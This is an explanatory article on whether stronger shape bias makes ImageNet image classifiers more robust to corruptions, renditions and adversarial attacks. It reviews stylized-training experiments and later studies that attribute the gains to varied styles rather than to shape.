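# Whether stronger shape bias makes image classifiers more robust to distribution shift and attack

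## What are shape bias and robustness, and why might one bring the other?

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a picture. Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. These examples usually come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million for training and another 50,000 for testing. Good networks make few errors on photographs like those in the training set, but networks have often done far worse than people on photographs full of noise or snow, on drawings, and on images altered to fool them. Robustness is the ability to stay accurate under such changes.

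Shape bias is one proposed explanation of the gap. People mostly identify an object by its shape, while many networks rely on its surface texture, such as fur or scales. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, measured the difference and argued that a network trained to rely more on shape also becomes more robust. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, builds up its answer from small overlapping patches of the image.) Researchers have disputed the claim ever since, partly because "shape bias" and "robustness" each cover several measurements, and a network can score high on one and low on another.

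### A cat in elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues use "shape" to mean the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline. A texture is a region of an image whose statistics stay the same from place to place. Elephant hide is an obvious example, but hundreds of bottles side by side also count because they form a pattern, even though each bottle has a shape.

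In an ordinary photograph, shape and texture indicate the same class, so a network's answer of "cat" doesn't show which one it used. The team first tested networks on images without texture. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and worse still on edge drawings. But their training set had contained nothing like an edge drawing, which alone might explain the failure. So the team made images that still look somewhat like photographs but combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The best known has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard network in this field, assigned 71% confidence to "tabby cat" for the original cat photograph and 64% to "Indian elephant" for the cat with elephant skin.

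Such a picture is a cue-conflict image, and most later studies use the same set of 1,280. To make the set, the team chose 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and knife. For each category they collected ten photographs of an object on a white background and three images of texture alone, replacing any image that at least one of their four test networks failed to recognise. They then combined objects with textures by style transfer, which keeps the layout of one image and changes its fine detail until the local statistics match those of another. The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 pairs, from which the team took five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape category and texture category. In 80 of the resulting 1,280 images the two categories are the same, as when a bicycle gets a bicycle texture. These images have no conflict to score, which leaves 1,200.

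Ten people took the test. They saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The team told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the team mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes onto the same 16 categories. The score uses S, the number of answers that match the shape, and T, the number that match the texture.

shape bias = S / (S + T)

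Shape bias runs from 0 to 1, and a value below 0.5 indicates a texture bias. People scored 0.96. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, scored 0.43, GoogLeNet 0.31, ResNet-50 0.22 and VGG-16 0.17. A separate group of people, told to ignore shape and click on the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias. The network figures are also reasonably consistent across laboratories. For a conventionally trained ResNet-50, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports 0.195, and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) reports 0.21.

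The shape bias formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a model can score high while rarely identifying either. A hypothetical model that gives 180 shape answers and 620 texture answers has a shape bias of 180/800, or 0.225, about that of a real ResNet-50. Another that gives 60 shape answers and 15 texture answers has a shape bias of 60/75, or 0.80, which is close to the human score, even though its answers for the other 1,125 of 1,200 images matched neither cue.

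Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 matched the shape in 11.7% of images and the texture in 48.4%, so the shape bias score leaves out about 40% of its answers, which matched neither. The score can also rise with no gain in recognising shape, if recognition of texture falls, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. The borrowed texture may not be purely texture either, since it brings colour and pieces of contour with it, according to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). A high shape bias therefore describes a preference among recognised cues and does not guarantee that a network recognises shape well.

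### Robustness to what?

This dispute involves three kinds of robustness, each with its own tests, and a network can do well on one kind and badly on another.

Corruption robustness concerns damaged photographs. The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test photographs: three sorts of noise, four of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each comes at five severities. For a corruption c, the corruption error compares a model's error rates E at the five severities with the error rates A of AlexNet:

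CE(c) = [E(c,1) + E(c,2) + … + E(c,5)] / [A(c,1) + A(c,2) + … + A(c,5)]

Dividing by AlexNet's error makes the corruptions comparable, since fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 resulting values, written as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better; an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7. Some studies instead report average accuracy on ImageNet-C, where higher is better.

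A second family of tests changes how the object is depicted. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The team searched Google Images for "sketch of" each class name, removed unsuitable results by hand, and added flipped and rotated copies where fewer than 50 usable sketches remained. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced the more varied ImageNet-R, short for renditions. It has 30,000 images covering 200 of the classes, mostly from the photo site Flickr, including cartoons, paintings, embroidery, origami, tattoos, toys and sculptures. ImageNet's collectors told annotators to exclude paintings and drawings, so most of this material is new to a network trained on ImageNet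 alone. Corrupted photographs and renditions are both cases of distribution shift, a systematic difference between a model's training images and its test images.

In an adversarial attack, an attacker looks for a small change to a particular image that will make a particular model misclassify it. A perturbation budget, written epsilon, caps the size of the change, most often by limiting how much any single pixel may change. In an example from *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023), an attack with a budget of 1% of the pixel range makes a ResNet-50 classify a photograph of bananas as a crocodile, though a person still clearly sees bananas.

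The usual method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For each pixel, it computes which direction of change would most increase the model's error and moves the pixel a small step that way. If any pixel has then changed by more than the budget allows, the method brings it back within the limit, and repeats the process. Projected gradient descent is now the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

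Corruption tests measure a model's average performance on images damaged in ways that don't depend on the model. An attack tests the worst case within the perturbation budget, using changes the attacker tailors to the model's weaknesses. There is no strong reason to expect a network that does well on one to do well on the other.

### Why clean accuracy has to come into it

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test photographs. A classifier with higher clean accuracy will usually do better on damaged photographs too, because it is better at classifying images in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The ordinary models' clean accuracy almost perfectly predicted their accuracy on a newly collected replica of the ImageNet test set.

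They illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. The first falls from 80% accuracy on clean images to 75% on shifted ones, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. Ranking by shifted accuracy puts the second model ahead, although it lost 14 points and the first lost 5. A simple correction is to compare retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the shifted or attacked images divided by clean accuracy. The first model retains 0.94 of its accuracy and the second retains 0.84.

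The same calculation shows how fragile an ordinary ResNet-50 is. Gavrikov and Keuper measured its clean accuracy at 76.15%. It scored 41.12% on corrupted photographs, 24.09% on sketches and 18.39% under attack, so it retained 0.54, 0.32 and 0.24 of its clean accuracy respectively. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.5/255, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. For ImageNet-R, the clean accuracy has to come from the same 200 classes, which are easier than the full thousand. Hendrycks and colleagues report ResNet-50 error rates of 7.9% on ordinary photographs of those classes and 63.9% on the renditions, so it retained 0.39 of its clean accuracy.

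Retained accuracy can be misleading because a model can improve the ratio by getting worse on clean photographs. A model that scores 40% on clean images and 36% on shifted ones retains 0.90 but is of little use. Taori and colleagues address this with two measures. Effective robustness is a model's shifted accuracy minus the accuracy expected from its clean accuracy, given the trend among ordinary models. Relative robustness is the change in shifted accuracy that a training method produces. They say a worthwhile method should improve both, and few of the models they tested did.

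### The argument from stable shape

Geirhos and colleagues argue that shape bias should help because noise and weather disrupt an object's texture more than its shape. Grain in a low-light photo, or falling snow, breaks up the fine pattern of a cat's fur but leaves the ears, back and tail where they were. In their words, "the object shape remains relatively stable". The distortion therefore removes the evidence used by a classifier that depends on fur, but preserves most of the evidence for one that depends on the outline.

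The argument also has to explain why networks neglect shape if shape is so dependable. Geirhos and colleagues' explanation is that ImageNet doesn't require it. They point to BagNets, networks that classify images using only small patches and so can't use an object's overall shape. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet still has the right class among its top five answers for 70% of ImageNet's test photographs. Since texture is nearly enough to do well on ImageNet, training on it does little to make networks learn shape.

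People are both shape-biased and robust. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a 16-category experiment in which observers were still right 50 to 60% of the time at a noise level where every network tested performed at chance. Training networks on distorted images had not closed the gap, because a network trained on one distortion became very good at handling it but improved little on others. This made the idea of a single property that would help against many distortions at once attractive. Geirhos and colleagues proposed shape-based recognition as a simple explanation of human robustness. They supported this by training networks on images repainted in the style of random paintings, which improved performance on most distortions.

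The reasoning seems strongest for sketches and other renditions, where the natural texture is gone and shape is most of what remains. Wang and colleagues found that AlexNet classified a sketch of an Afghan hound as a mop, presumably because of the fur. Hendrycks and colleagues note that people, by contrast, recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. The case is more mixed for corruptions, since fog and heavy blur weaken outlines as well as texture. It is more conjectural for attacks. An attack limited to tiny pixel changes cannot move a cat's ears, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that texture bias may be related to vulnerability, because attacks may exploit informative patterns too faint for people to see. But a network that relies on contours still computes them from pixels, so an attack can target that computation too.

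The human example is also weaker support than it first appears. People differ from ImageNet networks in many ways besides shape bias, and any of these might account for human robustness. Wichmann and Geirhos report that by 2021 some networks trained on very large collections had come close to human accuracy across a range of distorted and otherwise unusual images, and two had passed it. The networks in that comparison were still substantially more texture-biased than people.

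### Three claims under one slogan

"Shape bias improves robustness" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often gets presented as evidence for another.

The claim that shape bias brings robustness can mean three things. The first is that, across a model pool (the set of trained models in a study), models with higher shape bias tend to be more robust. Measuring the correlation is enough to test this. The second, which Geirhos and colleagues claimed, is that raising a network's shape bias makes the network more robust. Testing this causal claim takes an experiment that changes shape bias and as little else as possible. The third is that engineers should aim for human-like bias, which depends partly on what the classifier is for.

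Inferring cause from correlation is risky because of confounding, where a third factor affects both quantities. Suppose ten of twenty networks were trained with random noise added to the photographs. Hermann and colleagues found that this kind of data augmentation (altering training images at random so that a model learns to ignore the alterations) raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.195 to 0.307. The ten noise-trained networks will also do better on noisy test photographs because they were trained on noise. Across all twenty networks, robustness to noise will then rise with shape bias, even if shape bias contributed nothing. One check is to examine the noise-trained networks and the others separately. If the correlation disappears within each group, the noise training was producing it.

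Clean accuracy can confound a comparison in the same way, and so can a network's architecture (the layout of its layers and connections). To remove architecture as a confounder, Gavrikov and Keuper restricted their main comparison to 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in training. The training methods still differ in many ways besides their effect on shape bias.

Whether researchers should aim for shape bias is a separate question from whether it improves robustness. Raising shape bias might make a network more robust and still not be worthwhile, if it lowers clean accuracy too much or if another method works better. A vision scientist who wants a model of human sight has reason to want human-like bias whatever its effect on robustness. A hospital that wants to detect melanoma has no such reason, and Gavrikov and Keuper remark that it is not intuitively clear whether the case for shape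 bias applies to that task.

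## What did the first experiments with stylized training images find?

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether shape bias brings robustness by training networks on images repainted so that an object's texture no longer indicated its class. This training raised shape bias sharply, and some of the resulting networks classified damaged photographs much more accurately, but the network with the strongest shape bias was not the most robust.

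### Repainting ImageNet

The team gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting Stylized-ImageNet, a ring-tailed lemur keeps its outline and label, but the painting's brushwork and colours replace its fur. Because the choice of painting ignores the photograph's class, a network can't use the brushwork to predict that class. The team stylized each photograph only once, so Stylized-ImageNet is the same size as ImageNet.

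The team made the cue-conflict images with a slow form of style transfer that reworks a single image over many steps. To stylize more than a million photographs, they needed a faster method and chose AdaIN (adaptive instance normalization). AdaIN runs a photograph and a painting through a network, shifts and rescales the photograph's internal features to match the average and spread of the painting's, and turns the result back into an image. Using different methods for training and testing also kept a network from showing a high shape bias just because it had adapted to the quirks of one method. This protection is only partial, because both methods are forms of style transfer and may leave similar traces.

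The team used the small-patch BagNets to check that stylization had removed the original texture. Training and testing the 9 × 9 version on stylized images instead of photographs reduced its top-five accuracy from 70% to 10%. The accuracy of an unrestricted ResNet-50 fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

Training on stylized images also seemed to carry over well to photographs. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 82.6% top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs, while the one trained on ordinary photographs reached 16.4% on stylized images. However, the team started all their stylized training from networks already trained on ImageNet, because that gave better results. The first network had therefore already seen many photographs, which makes the asymmetry less striking.

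### Four versions of one network

The main comparison involves four ResNet-50 networks. The standard network trained only on ImageNet photographs. The stylized-only network trained for 60 epochs (passes through the training set) on Stylized-ImageNet. The mixed network trained for 45 epochs on both sets combined. The fine-tuned network, which the team called Shape-ResNet, is the mixed network after another 60 epochs of training on photographs alone.

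Training only on stylized images raised the network's shape bias from 0.22 to 0.81, and in many categories the bias was almost as strong as people's. AlexNet and VGG-16 gave similar results. Standard architectures can therefore learn to favour shape, which supports the team's view that texture bias comes from ImageNet.

The paper does not give shape bias measurements for the mixed and fine-tuned networks. Gavrikov and Keuper later measured shape bias in all four networks using the released weights, and the table below shows their values with the original results. The last column, retained accuracy, comes from their tests on corrupted photographs.

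| Network | Shape bias | Clean accuracy (%) | Object detection, Pascal VOC | Mean corruption error (lower is better) | Retained accuracy, corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21 | 76.13 | 70.7 | 76.7 | 0.54 |
| Stylized-only | 0.81 | 60.18 | 70.6 | 77.3 | 0.66 |
| Mixed | 0.35 | 74.59 | 74.0 | 69.3 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.20 | 76.72 | 75.1 | 73.8 | 0.57 |

The fine-tuned network, which beat the standard network on clean accuracy, has no more shape bias than the standard network. A separate measurement in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) agrees, putting its texture preference at 79.7%, which is a shape bias of 0.20. Sixty epochs of training on ordinary photographs had undone the increase in shape bias, so the network's name, Shape-ResNet, is misleading.

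The fine-tuned network may have kept some ability to use shape even though it no longer preferred it. Gavrikov and Keuper also tested the networks on stylized images from 16 categories, where texture doesn't help. The standard network scored 37% and the fine-tuned network 45%, so the fine-tuned network had kept a little of this ability. The mixed network shows that a network can recognise objects well without their texture and still rely on texture when it is available. It scored 91%, as high as the stylized-only network, but still chose texture about two-thirds of the time on cue-conflict images.

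Extra training may also explain some or all of the gain in clean accuracy, from 76.13% to 76.72%. The fine-tuned network had far more training than the standard one. It started from ImageNet weights, then made 45 passes through a double-sized set and 60 through the photographs. The team reported no network with the same amount of extra training on photographs alone, so the effect of the extra training is unknown.

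Object detection means finding each object in a picture and drawing a box around it. Geirhos and colleagues used each of the four networks as the front end of a detector called Faster R-CNN and scored it on the Pascal VOC photographs, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true box well enough. The fine-tuned network produced the largest gain, raising the score from 70.7 to 75.1. They thought this improvement made sense because the boxes follow an object's overall shape. But the fine-tuned network had no extra shape bias, and the stylized-only network, which had by far the strongest shape bias, produced no gain.

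### Noise, blur and the appendix table

The team first tested robustness with distorted images and human results from an earlier experiment. The distortions included random noise, lower contrast, filters that remove either coarse or fine detail, and "eidolon" manipulations, which scramble an image locally. The stylized-only network had trained on none of these, yet it beat the standard network on almost all of them and came close to human accuracy. The exception was the filter that removes fine detail, which blurs the image.

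The results on ImageNet-C were less favorable. The paper's main text reports that the mixed network had a mean corruption error of 69.3, compared with 76.7 for the standard network. It did better than the standard network on 13 of the 15 corruptions and slightly worse on zoom blur and brightness. The stylized-only network scored 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network.

Although the two networks nearly tied overall, they differed widely on individual corruptions. The stylized-only network's corruption error was 8 to 11 points lower than the standard network's on the three kinds of noise (71.2 versus 79.8 for Gaussian noise). It was also lower on contrast (63.6 versus 71.4) and snow (71.8 versus 77.8), and almost the same on frost and fog. But it was higher on defocus blur (88.8 versus 74.7), zoom blur (90.9 versus 79.9), changes in brightness (79.0 versus 56.6) and JPEG compression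 (89.3 versus 76.8).

The brightness result probably has little to do with shape or texture, because brightening a photograph leaves both mostly intact. It reflects the network's weakness on photographs in general, since its accuracy on uncorrupted ones was already 16 points lower. The same weakness affects the other 14 scores. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) also points out that ImageNet-C is distributed as compressed JPEG files, which added some further damage to the images. A network that handles JPEG compression badly may therefore lose a little accuracy on every corruption.

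Retained accuracy allows for the handicap, and by that measure the stylized-only network does best, at 0.66 against 0.54 for the standard network. This is the best evidence for shape bias in these data, but it isn't strong, partly because the ratio overstates the robustness of a network that does badly on clean photographs. The mixed network also retained 0.63 with a shape bias of only 0.35, so the further rise in shape bias to 0.81 came with very little extra robustness and a loss of 14 points in clean accuracy.

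Blur is a harder problem for the argument that shape survives damage better than texture. A blurred photograph loses the weave of a fabric or the grain of fur well before it loses the outline of the object, so a network that relies on shape should have an advantage, but the stylized-only network had trouble with blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain too much fine, sharp detail and that the network came to depend on crisp edges. Measurements by Gavrikov and Keuper fit this suggestion. They filtered photographs to keep only the coarsest 10 to 40% of the detail, then divided each network's accuracy on them by its accuracy on clean photographs. The standard network averaged 0.63 and the stylized-only network 0.56, so the stylized-only network's trouble with blur isn't just a result of low clean accuracy. That network seems to have needed sharp contours to use what it had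 learned about shape.

The paper tested robustness only to corruptions. In Gavrikov and Keuper's later tests, the network trained only on stylized images did better than the standard one on sketches but worse under attack.

### Stylized training for snow, fog and night driving

Several members of the same group soon tried the method on a more practical problem. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) tested how well detectors of the kind a self-driving car might use cope with bad weather. They applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to three photo datasets: Pascal VOC, COCO (which is larger and harder), and Cityscapes (street scenes). They trained Faster R-CNN on the original images, on stylized versions, or on both.

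Each entry in the table below gives the detection score on clean images, then the average score on corrupted images, and in brackets the share of the clean score retained. Pascal VOC scores use a more lenient standard than scores on the other two datasets, so scores aren't comparable across columns.

| Training images | Pascal VOC | COCO | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5 → 48.6 (0.60) | 36.3 → 18.2 (0.50) | 36.4 → 12.2 (0.33) |
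| Stylized | 68.0 → 50.0 (0.74) | 21.5 → 14.1 (0.66) | 28.5 → 14.7 (0.52) |
| Both | 80.4 → 56.2 (0.70) | 34.6 → 20.4 (0.59) | 36.3 → 17.2 (0.47) |

Object detection showed the same pattern as classification. Detectors trained only on stylized images kept the largest share of their clean score on corrupted images, but they did much worse on clean photographs. Training on both sets gave the best scores on corrupted images, with little or no loss on clean ones. It improved corrupted scores by 16% on Pascal VOC, 12% on COCO and 41% on Cityscapes, which is worthwhile for a change that needs no new labels or architecture. On COCO, however, replacing the detector's ResNet-50 with a larger network helped more than stylized images did, raising the corrupted score from 18.2 to 23.4.

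Simulated corruptions only approximate real weather, so the team also tested more natural conditions. They trained detectors on clear-weather driving footage and tested them on footage labelled rainy or snowy. Adding stylized images to the training set raised the rainy score from 27.6 to 28.0 and the snowy score from 23.6 to 24.2. These are small gains on an easy test, and Michaelis and colleagues note that many "rainy" images show only a wet road. For detectors trained on daytime scenes and tested at night, adding stylized images raised the score from 21.5 to 22.5. The effect was largest in realistic simulated fog on Cityscapes. In the thickest fog, the ordinary detector's score fell from 36.4 to 18.7, while the detector trained on both ordinary and stylized images scored 26.2.

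Michaelis and colleagues also rebuilt the detectors from the 2018 paper, in which only the front-end network had seen stylized images and the rest of the detector had trained on ordinary ones. Their standard detector scored 78.9 on clean Pascal VOC images, compared with 70.7 in the 2018 paper. The one with the fine-tuned network scored 79.0, so the gain on clean images fell from 4.4 points to 0.1. On COCO, the corresponding gain was 0.5. Some of the benefit on corrupted images remained, with the front end trained on both sets raising the corrupted Pascal VOC score from 45.7 to 50.6.

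The team described stylization as a way to reduce a model's focus on texture, but they didn't measure the shape bias of any detector. Their results are good evidence that stylized training makes detectors more robust, but little evidence of why. Others have since used stylization as just one of several forms of data augmentation. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) combines it with noise training, in batches that are 25% clean, 30% stylized and 45% noisy. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) is a more recent example.

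### Was shape bias the cause?

The researchers kept the architecture fixed, changed the training images and found that robustness to corruptions the networks had never trained on also changed. Adding stylized images to ordinary ones had this effect in classification and in detection on three datasets. It is reasonable to conclude that training on stylized images improves corruption robustness.

These results don't establish that stylized training improves robustness by raising shape bias. Stylizing an image removes the link between texture and class, but it also alters colour, contrast and fine detail, and combining the stylized and original sets doubles the number of training images. Any of these changes might help a network handle damaged images. The network trained on both sets also had more training. It started from ImageNet-trained weights and then had the equivalent of 90 epochs on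 a single set, while the network trained only on stylized images had 60.

Two comparisons in the original data count against shape bias as the main cause. The fine-tuned network had a lower corruption error than the standard one, 73.8 against 76.7, but practically the same shape bias. The mixed network had less than half the shape bias of the stylized-only network, but a much lower corruption error. Neither comparison is decisive, because the fine-tuned network had extra training and the stylized-only network was poor at recognising photographs of any kind. The possible causes can't be separated by comparing four networks that differ in several ways at once, and the paper reports only one network for each kind of training.

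Separating the effect of shape bias from the effect of the variety that paintings add requires networks that have a strong shape bias but were trained without that variety. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) describes such networks, trained on edge maps. They had a stronger shape bias than a network trained on stylized images but were considerably less robust.

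## Does stylized training help because of shape or because of varied images?

Stylized training pushes a network towards shape, but it also shows the network familiar objects in colours and brushwork that photographs rarely contain. That variety might help against noise or fog even if the network learns nothing more about shape. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, by Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, is the main attempt to separate the two effects. The team concluded that the varied styles produce the robustness and that shape bias is a byproduct. Their experiments are good evidence that varied styles matter but weaker evidence that shape bias doesn't, partly because of how the team measured shape bias.

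### Training sets with an ingredient missing

The team used 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 25,784 photographs for training and 1,000 for validation. This dataset was small enough for them to train many networks. Their main network was a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50.

They made several new training sets from these photographs. For the edge maps, a neural edge detector reduced each photograph to black-and-white outlines, which removes texture, colour and shading. They made the stylized photographs using the Stylized-ImageNet recipe. For the stylized edges, they applied a painting's style to an edge map, so the image has an outline and a random style but none of the photograph's own texture. For the last set, they blended each stylized edge map half and half with the original photograph, which restores the natural texture.

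If shape bias produces robustness, training on edge maps should work well and training on the blend should work less well, because the blend's texture still predicts the class. If variety produces robustness, the blend should work well and plain edge maps should help little.

The networks trained in two stages, first for 75 epochs on one of the new sets, then for another 75 on that set and ordinary photographs in equal numbers. One network switched sets, training on edge maps in the first stage and on stylized and ordinary photographs in the second. The baseline trained only on ordinary photographs, for 100 epochs. All of them reached about 87% clean accuracy, so clean accuracy can't explain the differences between them on corrupted images, though it could in the original experiments.

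Training on both edge maps and photographs lowered clean accuracy because the two look so different. In the second stage, the team therefore gave edge maps, plain or stylized, one hundredth of the weight of photographs, while stylized photographs kept their full weight. The networks trained on edge maps learned mostly from ordinary photographs in their last 75 epochs, which may explain some of their lower robustness.

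### Randomizing style inside the network

The team also developed a way to vary style without repainting anything. Each filter in a convolutional network produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image. The average and spread of these numbers capture much of the image's style. Where AdaIN takes a new average and spread from a painting, style randomization draws them at random:

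X̂ᵢ = σ̂ᵢ × (Xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ + μ̂ᵢ

Xᵢ is the i-th feature map, μᵢ its average and σᵢ its standard deviation. The method subtracts μᵢ from the map and divides by σᵢ, which gives the map an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then multiplies by a new standard deviation σ̂ᵢ, drawn at random between 0.1 and 1, and adds a new average μ̂ᵢ, drawn at random between −1 and 1. For example, if a map has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 5 at a cat's ear becomes 1 after the first step. If σ̂ᵢ is 0.5 and μ̂ᵢ is −0.2, the second step turns it into 0.3. The ear still stands out from its surroundings because the same change applies everywhere in the map, but the map's overall level can no longer be used to identify the style.

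The team applied this before each of the ResNet-18's four main stages, and only to ordinary photographs. For a network trained on photographs alone, it raised the number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 86.

### The most robust network was not the most shape-biased

Only 100 of the standard cue-conflict images have both a shape and a texture from the 20 classes. The table below gives the team's counts on those images and the shape bias calculated from them with the usual formula. Mean corruption accuracy is average accuracy on ImageNet-C, so higher is better.

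| Training images besides photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Mean corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.69 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.01 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.55 |
| Stylized edges | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.81 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.64 |
| Stylized edges blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 78.96 |

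Mummadi and colleagues' main contrast is that training on edge maps produces more shape bias than training on stylized photographs, yet leaves the network almost 16 points less accurate on corrupted images. But the shape-bias ranking depends on the measure. The paper counts shape answers, of which the edge-map network gave 46 and the stylized-photograph network 34. The usual formula divides shape answers by the total of shape and texture answers, which reverses the ranking, giving 0.75 for edge maps and 0.94 for stylized photographs. The network trained on stylized photographs almost never chose the texture, but for 64 of the 100 images it chose neither cue, and the formula leaves those images out.

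Two of the team's other tests support their ranking. In one, they cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape but keeps the local texture. The network trained on stylized photographs still classified 35.6% correctly with a 4 × 4 grid and 18.5% with an 8 × 8 grid, compared with 28.4% and 11.2% for the edge-map network. The edge-map network therefore seems to have depended more on how an object's parts fit together, although shuffling also adds straight seams, which might disturb a network trained on outlines more than others. In the other test, which used edge maps of the validation photographs, the edge-map network recognised 77.9%, the stylized-photograph network 48.6% and the baseline 18.5%. The edge-map network had trained on such images, but it could clearly recognise objects from their outlines, and this ability did not make it robust.

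Two comparisons in the table don't depend on the choice of measure. Training on edge maps raised both the number of shape answers and the ratio well above the baseline, but corruption accuracy fell by 2.7 points. (The baseline counts match those of a network trained without style randomization. With style randomization, the baseline gave 18 shape answers and 20 texture answers, a ratio of 0.47, still well below 0.75.) The blend produced the most robust network, which had fewer shape answers and a lower ratio than any other except the baseline. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between corruption accuracy and shape bias is 0.26 using the ratio and −0.14 using the number of shape answers. Six networks are too few for either correlation to mean much, but there is no sign of a strong relationship.

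The evidence for varied styles is more consistent. Adding painted styles to edge maps raised corruption accuracy by almost 10 points, but shape bias rose too, so that step alone can't show whether shape or variety helped. Blending the photographs back in then raised accuracy by another 7 points while shape bias fell sharply. The size of that gain is uncertain because the training weights differed, but any gain is hard to explain if shape bias is the main cause.

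The team's explanation is that training images improve robustness most when they vary widely in appearance but still resemble photographs. It found that balanced blends of photographs and stylized edges worked better than blends made almost entirely of either, and that styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings. How closely the images must resemble photographs is unclear. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* reports that stylizing computer-generated training images lowered their quality on a standard measure but made them surprisingly useful for training.

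### Do the results hold for other networks?

With only 100 test images, a few different answers would change the ratios noticeably. The paper gives 34 shape answers for the stylized-photograph network in one table and 32 in another. The repeats with other networks are therefore important. The table below shows their mean corruption accuracy, with the number of shape answers out of 400 in brackets. The paper gives no texture counts for these runs, so the usual ratio can't be calculated. In 300 of the 400 images, the texture comes from a class outside the 20, so no texture answer was possible.

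| Network | Photographs only | Edge maps | Blend | Stylized photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, different normalization | 57.8 (58) | 50.8 (128) | 72.0 (91) | 72.9 (151) |
| ResNet-50 | 58.0 (65) | 52.2 (164) | 78.1 (102) | 78.2 (141) |
| DenseNet-121 | 62.7 (55) | 60.2 (167) | 79.0 (118) | 80.3 (154) |
| MobileNetV2 | 56.5 (90) | 56.0 (160) | 70.0 (138) | 72.2 (189) |

Edge maps increased the number of shape answers in all four networks and improved corruption accuracy in none, so that finding looks solid. The paper's main contrast is less secure, because in two of the four networks edge maps produced fewer shape answers than stylized photographs did, even by the team's own count. The blend also lost its narrow lead, finishing between 0.1 and 2.2 points behind stylized photographs, but it still came close with far fewer shape answers.

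For DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, the team added a control that blended photographs with plain edge maps, which kept the outlines and natural texture but had no painted style. It scored 65.0 and 60.3, respectively. Painting the edges before blending raised these scores to 79.0 and 70.0. It also raised the number of shape answers, from 69 to 118 and from 94 to 138, but edge maps alone produced still more shape answers and brought no robustness.

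A larger run used 200 classes and 880 cue-conflict images. The baseline gave 90 shape answers and scored 35.8% on corrupted images, while the network trained on stylized photographs gave 273 and scored 52.4%. The network trained on edge maps before stylized photographs gave the most shape answers, 337, but scored only 47.7%. These results support the team's conclusion at a larger scale. However, the run didn't repeat the two most informative comparisons, because it had no network trained on edge maps alone and none trained on the blend.

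### Are outlines the right kind of shape?

A defender of shape bias can object that edge maps represent shape poorly. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, argue that edges alone convey little useful shape information when part of the object is hidden. Edge maps may also be fragile, because image corruption that barely affects an object's overall form can break up its outlines or add false edges. Mummadi and colleagues' results on individual corruptions are consistent with this concern. Their edge-map network did better than the baseline on speckle noise (67.8% against 61.3%), but worse on frost (61.0% against 66.6%) and pixelation (70.9% against 78.5%).

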